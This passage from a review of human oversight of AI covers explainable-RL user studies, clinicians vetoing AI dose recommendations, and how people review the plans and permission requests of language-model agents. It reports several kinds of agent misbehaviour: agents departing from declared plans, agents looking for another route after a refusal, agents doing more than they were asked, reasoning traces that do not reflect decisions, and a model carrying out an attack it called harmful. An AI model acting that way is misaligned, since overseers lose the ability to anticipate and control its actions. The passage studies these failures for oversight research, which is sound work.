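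Even a rough surrogate can help engineers find a weakness in the original policy if the original stays in control. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues fitted surrogates with only two regions to the swimming robot's policies. The robot's body is symmetrical, so a formula that works when it bends one way should also work when it bends the other. They mirrored the boundary of a region and made the robot use that region's formula whenever it was in the mirrored states. This often raised the return, which suggests that the original policy had not fully learned the symmetry. They tested the change by running the original policy with and without it, so the evidence did not depend on the surrogate being an accurate copy.

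## Whether explanations help people predict, trust and intervene

Even an explanation that describes the original policy perfectly is useless to an overseer who cannot act on it. The overseer has to understand the explanation, predict what the system will do, recognise when that would be harmful, and intervene. People may manage one step and fail at the next, so a study in which they read a decision tree correctly does not show that they would stop a dangerous action.

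Few researchers have tested any of these steps. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 16 of the 74 papers that Milani and colleagues surveyed included user studies.

### Measuring what people do with an explanation

Studies that do involve people often ask only for opinions, such as how clear an explanation seems. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that opinions cannot show whether an explanation works. They want researchers to measure what people can do with it as well, and they compare several ways of doing so:

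| Measure | What participants do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next-action prediction | Predict the system's next action or actions | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long episodes |
| Goal prediction | Pick the system's overall goal from a list | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal prediction | Predict what the system will try to achieve in the next few steps | Nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal |
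| Counterfactual prediction | Identify a change in the situation that would change the action | Some explanations already contain the answer |
| Task completion | Do a job together with the system | People may do well without any explanation |
| Time taken | Answer a question or finish a job | Very noisy |

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a condition with no explanation. Otherwise, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

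### Working out an action by hand

People can follow small readable policies quickly. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave 15 people three cart-pole policies: a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network with simplified weights. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states. They were faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as more usable than the network. After then seeing the full network, they consistently said they would have given up if they'd had to use it. The study compared times and ratings, so it does not show whether people made fewer mistakes with the tree.

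The 50 participants in the study by Qian and colleagues had a similar task. They worked out which action a surrogate tree would choose in four Ms. Pac-Man states, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the tree. This tests whether people can read the surrogate but not whether they can predict the network it copies. If a reader finds the tree's action with probability $r$ and the tree has fidelity $f$, the reader predicts the network correctly with a probability of roughly

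$$r \times f$$

ignoring the occasional case where two errors cancel out. Someone who read the spacecraft tree correctly 90 percent of the time would predict the network only about 70 percent of the time, because that tree's fidelity was 78 percent.

The four questions also do not fit the tree in the paper. They give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, such as 15,111.683 for feature 12, but that tree begins by testing feature 13. The values do fit the tree in the earlier version of the work, where the first test compares feature 12 with a threshold of similar size, so the answers probably concern that older tree.

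### Predicting the next move

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could predict an agent's actions. The agents were an engineer that clears rubble and a medic that treats victims in a simulated rescue mission. The researchers fitted a decision tree to the agents' behaviour, took the tree's tests that led to the current action, and had a language model turn them into a short explanation. The 29 participants watched part of an episode and predicted the agent's next move, then read an explanation and predicted again.

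With these explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were 4.0 times as high as without any. A person who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 80 percent of the time. Explanations by a human expert did not lead to significantly better predictions.

Two other kinds of explanation did much worse. In one, the language model worked from examples of the agent's behaviour instead of the tree. The other was a plain list of the same tree tests, with no language model to interpret them. The odds of a correct prediction were 14.2 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with the example-based ones, and 18.1 times as high as with the plain list. Both ratios are far above 4.0, so people probably predicted less accurately with either alternative than with no explanation. The plain list contained the same information from the tree as the successful explanations, so it failed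 because of its presentation rather than its fidelity.

Participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to the example-based ones. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it might fit a different strategy. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark false statements and found that the marks were not significantly related to which statements were false. They conclude that people cannot reliably detect such errors, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out some ability.

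This is good evidence only that an explanation can improve prediction of a single move by agents with simple strategies, such as exploring every room before clearing any rubble. Predictions further ahead may be harder. When the researchers had GPT-4 predict the next action from the tree-based explanations, it was right 80 percent of the time if a rescue-first agent was still on its way to a goal. If the current action would complete the goal, it was right only 40 percent of the time, because the explanation contained little about what the agent would do afterwards.

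### Recognising what a system is trying to do

An overseer who knows a system's goal can anticipate roughly where a long series of actions is heading. Towers and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal the goal. They trained separate Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. Then 100 people saw moments from the game with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

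- a video of the agent in a similar situation from its training;
- a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, as a graph and in words;
- a sentence that describes its next action;
- an importance map of the screen for its next action.

| Explanation | Correct answers (25% by chance) | Correct when "very confident" | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
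| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Importance map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

The two explanations about the future did best, but only the video helped with every goal. With the video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four answers right, compared with five to nine for each of the other kinds of explanation. About five would do so by guessing.

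Most of the reward forecast's advantage came from the agent that was trying to lose a life. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the sign of the numbers, and they identified it 50.5 percent of the time. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged only about 30 percent. A harmful goal would not stand out this way if the designers had expressed it as a positive reward.

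People can also identify a goal correctly because they expected it rather than because they learned it from the explanation. When shown only the next action, participants identified the agent that was trying to survive 46.5 percent of the time. But they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers overall, and Towers and colleagues suspect that people found it more plausible than losing on purpose. An overseer with the same bias would be slow to recognise a system with a strange or harmful goal. Importance maps did not correct this bias. Participants who saw them most often answered that the agent trying to die wanted to eat dots.

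Accuracy generally rose with confidence only for the video. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about importance maps, and 24 percent of those answers were correct. Their ratings of how well they understood each explanation were no better a guide to accuracy. They felt they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, although it barely helped them. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although their accuracy with it was the second highest.

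The study had no condition without an explanation. The next-action sentence is a reasonable substitute, since Gyevnar and Towers suggest using such a description as a baseline. The video raised accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with that sentence. But the video mostly lets people watch the agent play, so ordinary observation might have worked equally well. Towers and colleagues add that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and that the study had no attention checks to catch people who rushed.

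These results are compatible with those from the rescue mission. Describing the tests behind one action can reveal a simple strategy, while stating only the action leaves several goals possible.

### Finding out why a system failed

Explanations can also help people diagnose failures. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people a simulated robot that had learned to make coffee from invented recipes. After training the robot, the researchers moved, blocked or removed an object, which caused it to fail or work inefficiently. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

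All participants saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how the world should have looked for the robot to choose the right action. Two learned models make this picture. A forward model predicts the state $s_{t+1}$ to which the right action $a_t$ would have led. A reverse model, trained on the robot's experience in reverse order, then estimates the state before it:

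$$P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

| What had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| An unnecessary object was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| A necessary object was in a different place | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Something blocked a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| A necessary object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All cases | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The improvement is large, but a participant could spot the missing object by comparing the picture with the snapshot, without learning anything about the robot's policy. Gyevnar and Towers warn that tests of counterfactual explanations can have this problem. It matters less to an overseer, who benefits from finding the cause however the picture reveals it.

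Real failures may be harder to diagnose. Singh and colleagues trained each robot in a single unchanging world so that any change would confuse it, and they made sure one snapshot showed the moment it went wrong. Participants explained failures that had already happened. The researchers suggest that people could use the snapshots to control a robot by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this.

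### Using an explanation while doing something else

An overseer may have to read an explanation while doing other work. Paleja and colleagues compared prediction with teamwork in the building game Minecraft, where a robot gathered materials and crafted parts while a person built a house. The robot acted on two small, hand-designed decision trees with four leaves each. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other chose the robot's action. Participants who saw the trees saw the robot's real policy, so the explanation was perfectly faithful.

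In the first experiment, 48 people watched three episodes of about ten minutes, one with no explanation, one with a short status phrase taken from the active leaves, and one with the full trees and the current path highlighted. The researchers interrupted the game every two minutes to ask questions. Both explanations helped people understand how the robot made decisions, but only the trees significantly improved projection, the ability to predict what the robot would do.

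In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot as quickly as they could. The researchers classed 13 of them as novices and 17 as experts, based on how fast they had built it alone. Novices finished sooner with the status phrases than with no explanation, but not with the trees. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and also slower when the display included both of the robot's trees rather than only the one that determined its action.

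This is probably because people in the first experiment only had to watch, while those in the second had to divide their attention between reading and building. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already predict what a cooperative robot would do well enough, so the explanation mainly distracted them. Bainbridge described a similar problem for operators who had to check a computer's advice on top of their own work.

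These findings are tentative because the groups were small and the researchers divided people into novices and experts only after finding two clusters in their building times. Building speed also doesn't measure oversight. Participants had no harmful action to catch, and someone who builds more slowly because they are watching the robot might be the better overseer. Still, the experiment shows that an accurate, tiny tree can improve people's predictions in a quiz without improving their performance in the building task.

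### Trust can rise when the system has not improved

Paleja and colleagues told participants in the building experiment that they would work with three different robots, but all three ran the same program. Participants rated the robot that displayed its trees as more intelligent than the one that explained nothing. Those who saw only the tree that determined the robot's action also trusted it more. Since the robots were equally capable, the display alone caused the difference. Novices and experts gave similar ratings, even though explanations slowed the experts down.

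In the coffee experiment, participants who received pictures also reported more trust, although every video showed the robot failing or working badly. They may have been rating their trust in the error reports, since one survey statement refers to being wary of "the tool". More trust in the reports would be reasonable because the pictures did help, but participants had no good reason to trust the robot more.

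Qian and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in the surrogate tree from 1 to 5. Because participants rated only one tree, the ratings cannot show whether their trust was calibrated. Testing calibration requires systems or recommendations of different quality, so that researchers can see whether people rely more on the better ones.

The effect of explanations on workload seems to depend on the task. In the coffee experiment, people with pictures reported a lower workload and took about as long as the others, 3.55 minutes per case compared with 3.68. Diagnosing the fault was their only task, and the pictures made it easier. In Minecraft, people had to divide their attention between the explanation and a task they could do without it.

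### Doctors who can reject a recommendation

The closest test of whether explanations help people intervene comes from treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors repeatedly adjust fluids and blood-pressure drugs, but nobody knows the best doses for each patient. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to recommend doses.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients and chose doses for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI recommendation with four explanations, and the doctor could revise the doses. Finally, the doctor took the role of an overseer with a veto and said whether they would stop the recommendation if the system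 were about to carry it out automatically.

The researchers invented the recommendations, so that they knew which were unsafe. Each doctor received four safe ones and two with extreme over- or underdoses. The explanations imitated those of a reinforcement learning system:

- how much higher the recommended dose's Q-value was than those of the alternatives;
- the predicted effect of a change in dose on the patient's short-term risk of death;
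- the five most important inputs;
- the three training cases that had influenced the recommendation most.

Doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. They either stopped an unsafe recommendation or asked for a senior colleague's opinion on it 92 percent of the time. The paper's abstract compares this 92 percent with the 29 percent, although the 29 percent excludes requests for a second opinion. Junior doctors made such requests more often than senior ones (70 against 28 percent). Doctors changed the dose only 5 percent of the time when the nurse tried to talk them out of their decision.

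These doctors were clearly able to tell the two kinds of recommendation apart. But whether such a veto is worthwhile also depends on how common unsafe recommendations are. In the experiment, a third were unsafe, and about 59 percent of the doctors' stops were correct. In the earlier hypothetical example, 2 percent of plans were harmful, harm cost 100 and a stop cost 5. An overseer with the doctors' rates would lose an average of

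$$0.02 \times 0.17 \times 100 + (0.02 \times 0.83 + 0.98 \times 0.29) \times 5 \approx 1.84$$

per plan, only slightly less than the 2.00 lost by never intervening. A needless stop may cost less in a hospital, where the doctor can simply give a different reasonable dose. On the other hand, Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using such extreme doses may have made the unsafe recommendations easier to catch than they would be in practice.

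The experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped, because every doctor saw them, but eye-tracking gives indirect evidence. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the increase was in fixations on the recommendation itself. The explanations drew 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

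The simplest interpretation is that doctors used their own knowledge to reject absurd doses and did not need the explanations. However, the sample was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations, and a doctor can use an explanation without looking at it for longer. Opinions were again a poor guide, because doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of each kind did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

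Doctors also do more than accept or reject an AI's advice. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, had 24 intensive-care clinicians make decisions on real sepsis cases with recommendations from an AI system. Explanations generally raised their confidence in the AI, but did not make them uniformly agree with its advice. Some clinicians ignored the advice and some trusted it, but they also often followed one part while rejecting or delaying another, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "negotiation". An overseer who can change part of a plan has more options than one who can only stop it. But a forecast that assumes the doctor will follow the whole plan is unreliable if they follow only part of it.

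### Operators who can reject a plan

Military research offers more direct evidence that information about a system helps people reject its mistakes. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) studied how an intelligent agent's transparency affected performance, trust and workload when participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with its help. In this field, transparency means how aware the operator is of what the agent is doing, what it has decided and what it intends. The designs draw on the theory of situation awareness.

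*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) summarises tests of displays for a group of vehicles and for a robot that accompanies infantry. As transparency increased, teams performed better and participants' trust became more appropriate. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems reports that operators in the vehicle experiments were better at accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones when the agent was more transparent, which means they calibrated their reliance on it rather than simply trusting it more.

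It is less clear which information made the difference. A more transparent display may add the agent's reasons, its predictions and facts about the situation, and any of these could help an operator spot a bad plan. The evidence is also limited. In a technical report, Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, counted only five studies that varied the level of transparency and measured effects such as performance, workload and trust.

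More information does not always help. In another experiment on human–agent teams, access to the agent's reasoning made operators less complacent, but additional information that created ambiguity encouraged complacency again, worsened performance and led to poorly calibrated trust. In a follow-up experiment where operators had more information about their surroundings, access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency.

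### The missing comparison

The evidence is stronger that explanations help people understand and predict a policy than that they help people intervene. People can follow small decision trees, and some explanations help them predict the next action or find the cause of a failure. The military experiments suggest that information about an agent can also help people reject bad plans. But none of these studies shows that explaining a trained policy leads overseers to stop more of its unsafe actions.

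These studies also don't show whether overseers would act in time. The doctors had no time limit, the participants in the rescue mission and Ms. Pac-Man studies had nothing to stop, and those in the coffee experiment saw the failure before they diagnosed it. To test whether a plan preview gives people enough warning, researchers would need a task in which a late intervention fails.

The sepsis experiment could be extended to test the effect of explanations by hiding them from half of the doctors, but it would have to be much larger. Suppose that doctors without explanations stop 83 percent of unsafe recommendations and that explanations raise this to 92 percent, which would cut the number missed by about half. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

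$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.83 \times 0.17 + 0.92 \times 0.08\right]}{(0.92-0.83)^2} \approx 208$$

decisions about unsafe recommendations. With two such decisions per doctor, that means about 208 doctors in total, and more if each doctor's two decisions tend to be alike. Festor and colleagues had 38. The researchers would also have to count how many safe recommendations each group stopped, because an explanation that made doctors suspicious of everything would raise both numbers.

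## Whether the written plans of language-model agents can be relied on

Many AI agents now run on large language models. A coding agent asked to fix a bug, for example, writes a command, runs it, reads the result and repeats until it has finished. Its state is all the text so far, which may include thousands of lines of code, and its action can be any command it can write. A small decision tree can't copy such a policy, because there is no short list of measurements for the tree to test or of actions for its leaves. But a language-model agent can describe in words what it is going to do, which a network balancing a pole cannot.

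An overseer may read three different texts from such an agent:

- A *plan* lists steps before the agent takes them. In most systems it is only advisory. The software adds the plan to the model's input, but nothing stops the agent from doing something else.
- A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model generates on the way to an answer or action. It commits the agent to nothing, and the next action need not match its conclusion.
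- A *permission request* shows one action and waits for approval. It is the most binding of the three, because the software runs the command that the overseer saw.

Even a permission request specifies only the command, not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Refusing a request may not stop the agent because, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents are designed to look for another way to proceed.

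### The case for reading plans

A written plan lets an overseer preview an agent's planned actions without a simulator. It is in plain language and can cover a whole task, and the overseer can change it before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) adds that separating planning from execution gives people an overall idea of what the agent will do, which makes the individual steps easier to follow and correct.

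Plans also give people more to judge than most permission requests do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval screens and finds that most show only a bare command on a single line. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39 percent of its plans but only 3 percent of its permission requests. Users clearly don't approve plans automatically, but they may reject one because they prefer a different design rather than because they have spotted a danger.

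### How well people judge plans

He and colleagues tested whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. They gave 248 people six everyday tasks and a simulated assistant built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. For each task, the assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action. Three plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The researchers asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

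The table compares the 63 people who had no control with the 61 who could edit only the plan:

| Task | Original plan | Trusted it (no control) | Correct result (no control) | Correct result (plan editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% | 75% |
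| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% |

People without control trusted the flawed plans 86 percent of the time on average and the correct ones 87 percent of the time, so their trust barely depended on whether a plan was correct. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant always left one out because it took only one action per step. The trip plan was correct, but the assistant usually carried it out by choosing an itinerary that did not match the request. The credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw, so trusting it was more reasonable than the researchers' scoring suggests.

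Editing improved the currency results and worsened the alarm results. The other differences in the last two columns were not statistically significant, but editing lowered the quality of all three correct plans. Checking each action raised the success rate on the trip from 6 to 23 percent. People who controlled both the plan and its execution reported a higher workload, and their overall success rate was 56 percent, compared with 54 percent for people with no control.

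Some of these mistakes may be specific to the assistant, because participants had to learn its rule of one action per step from a short tutorial. Newer models also write better plans, which makes flaws rarer, but recent studies suggest that people still miss those that remain. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. They were often highly confident when they missed the silent defects, because they ran only generic checks or misread evidence of the fault. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped 12 people find computer-use agents' errors faster, but when they missed an error, they reported higher confidence that the agent was right.

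### Approving one action at a time

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. To find out whether people would notice a harmful command, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

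An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89 percent. Human review would have added little, since people caught only six commands that the classifier let through. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and without one, the 89 percent doesn't show how well the classifier distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones.

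Anthropic has since made the classifier the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, so these overseers now see far fewer requests. The software returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Many users had already stopped approving each action. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, writes that new users let Claude Code run without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. They have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when needed, which works only if they notice problems in time.

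High approval rates are poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. Software practitioners in that study described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. A person checking one command at a time can easily overlook this. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do.

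### Whether agents follow their plans

Reviewing an agent's plan, however carefully, is of little use if the agent does not follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans for web, programming and simulated household tasks. They then passed each plan to an ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. A program counted a plan as followed if every step the program could check happened in the declared order, even if the agent took other actions in between.

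Agents followed between 12 and 68 percent of their plans, depending on the model and the type of task. They followed long plans least often. In one set of web tasks, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4 followed 73 percent of the shortest plans but only 6 percent of those with more than ten steps. The test was strict, since one missing step counted as a failure, and the models were smaller than the best available. An agent may also have good reason to change course, for example if the bug it is fixing turns out to be in a different file, but the overseer who approved the plan then no longer knows what will happen next.

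An overseer who edits a plan needs the agent to follow someone else's instructions. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied this in 21,120 runs of a coding agent. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. They scored compliance as

$$PC = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{focus})^{1/3}$$

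Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur, order is the share that first occur in the right sequence, and focus falls below 1 if the agent adds phases of its own. In one run, the agent found the code, patched it and submitted the result without writing a test. Its coverage and order were both 0.5 and its focus was 1, which gives a score of 0.63. An agent can therefore get a score that seems fairly high even if it skips every safeguard in the plan.

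Models differed in how closely they followed the plan. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, while DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing to the plan but often left phases out or changed their order. Average compliance was 13 percent lower on a harder set of bugs. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and helped agents fix more bugs. Adding sensible phases early in the plan sometimes made results worse, particularly when the phases did not fit the model's usual way of working. An overseer's well-meant edit can therefore do harm even if the agent tries to follow it.

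### Whether the reasoning explains the behaviour

A text is *faithful* if it reflects what produces the action. Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly in a language model, so many test whether the text helps someone predict what the model will do when the situation changes slightly.

The most favourable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the benefit of the explanation is

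$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

The gain is the fraction of errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 75 to 80 percent is a gain of 0.2. The models' explanations had gains of 0.11 to 0.37, and using their reasoning traces instead led to the same conclusion. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

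However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that human participants and language-model judges both predicted a model's answers to altered questions better after reading its explanation. The study used older models, including GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer helped the judges no more than a justification written afterwards. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by 30.2 percentage points with the reasoning and 31.5 with the justification, while the stronger judge's rose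 by 14.9 and 15.6. An overseer should therefore not assume that a reasoning trace is a better guide to the model's decision just because the model wrote it before answering.

These studies used short questions where the factors to mention were fairly obvious. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and ran experiments to find its cause. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the misleading names had caused it. In models that write out their reasoning, the researchers found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the reasoning trace. This result matters more for oversight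 than the average gain on routine questions, because overseers most need to anticipate unexpected behaviour.

A model's answers about an action may also differ from what it does during a task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, found that in simulated replays of a security incident, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 often carried out an attack that, when asked separately, it described as harmful to real people.

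Researchers disagree about what to do with such explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to come from introspection, and that tests based on a single run are unreliable because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training models by rewarding explanations that let an outsider predict the model's behaviour. A model trained this way could become more predictable partly by changing its behaviour to fit its explanations, which would help an overseer as much as more accurate explanations would.

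### Reasoning that may not steer the car

Some robots and self-driving cars use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images into movements and may write out their reasoning first. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls this reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the policy chooses its path, so reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

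In their set-up, the policy describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre and names it, for example "keep lane". It then produces a path for the car. If $o$ is the camera image, $z$ the written reasoning and $a$ the path, then

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\,\pi(z \mid o)$$

The image appears in both factors, so the policy can choose a path directly from the image and ignore the text. If the text controlled the car, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" would make the car turn right. Bush and colleagues ran a similar test on the Sokoban network's internal plans by changing a plan and watching what the player did.

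Checking that the text is consistent is easier than checking that it affects the path. The text is consistent if the description fits the image, the justification fits the description and the path fits the justification. Foutter and colleagues show that faithful reasoning must pass this check, but unfaithful reasoning can pass it too. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road. The policy might use the image to generate the text "change lanes because of the tree" and, separately, a path around the tree. The text and the path would match, but editing the text would not change the path.

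Foutter and colleagues also compared a driving model called Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve its paths. The paths often improved even when an annotator judged that the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. This shows only that the quality of the text is loosely linked to the quality of the driving. It doesn't show whether the path depends on the text, because they didn't change the text to see whether the path changed too.

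They then trained a policy to produce more consistent reasoning. On images edited to show rare situations, it responded to the changes 1.6 times as well as a leading existing policy. Better consistency may therefore make driving more robust, but it does not prove that the text causes the action.

### Plans and surrogates

A written plan or explanation, like a surrogate policy, can be easy to read and still predict the wrong action. Surrogates are easier to check because software can measure their fidelity directly. People have to interpret a written plan before they can compare it with actions, and two readers may expect different things from "clean up the configuration". An agent may also write different plans for the same request, whereas a decision tree always gives the same action for the same state.

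One advantage of a written plan over a surrogate is that the plan becomes part of the input from which the model chooses its next action, whereas a surrogate has no effect on the original policy. Repeating the plan changed what coding agents did, so the plan must have had some influence. Engineers can strengthen this influence through training or reminders, or have software enforce the plan.

### When the agent can do only what the overseer approved

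If software allows only the approved steps, the overseer no longer has to ask whether the agent will keep to its plan. The plan then limits the agent's actions, as a binding local policy tree does, even if the agent's reasoning is unfaithful.

Enforcing a plan need not make an agent less capable. Oota and colleagues replaced the ordinary agent loop with programs that impose the type of plan the model has chosen. The success rate rose from 48 to 92 percent in the household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent in a set of programming tasks. But the best type of plan for the household tasks was "search", in which the agent carries out several candidate plans and keeps the best result. Some of the gain may come from these extra attempts, which an agent cannot make when its actions have lasting effects, such as paying a bill. In another type, the agent rewrites the remaining steps after each result,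 so the software enforces a way of planning but not the particular steps that an overseer read.

The protection from enforcing a plan also depends on how precisely the plan describes each action. A step such as "Fix the bug" permits almost any command. A plan that lists exact commands permits far fewer, but one of them may still run a script with unknown contents. Engineers can limit the damage by running the agent in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 percent.

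A precise plan is also more likely to fail when something unexpected happens. The agent must then ask for approval of a new plan, because if it can revise the plan without asking, the original approval no longer limits what it does. Frequent requests could tire the overseer, just as approving single commands does.

Enforcing a plan also makes the overseer's judgement of it more important, because the agent will carry out the plan's mistakes too. In He and colleagues' currency task, the assistant followed the approved plan one action per step and left out a transaction every time.
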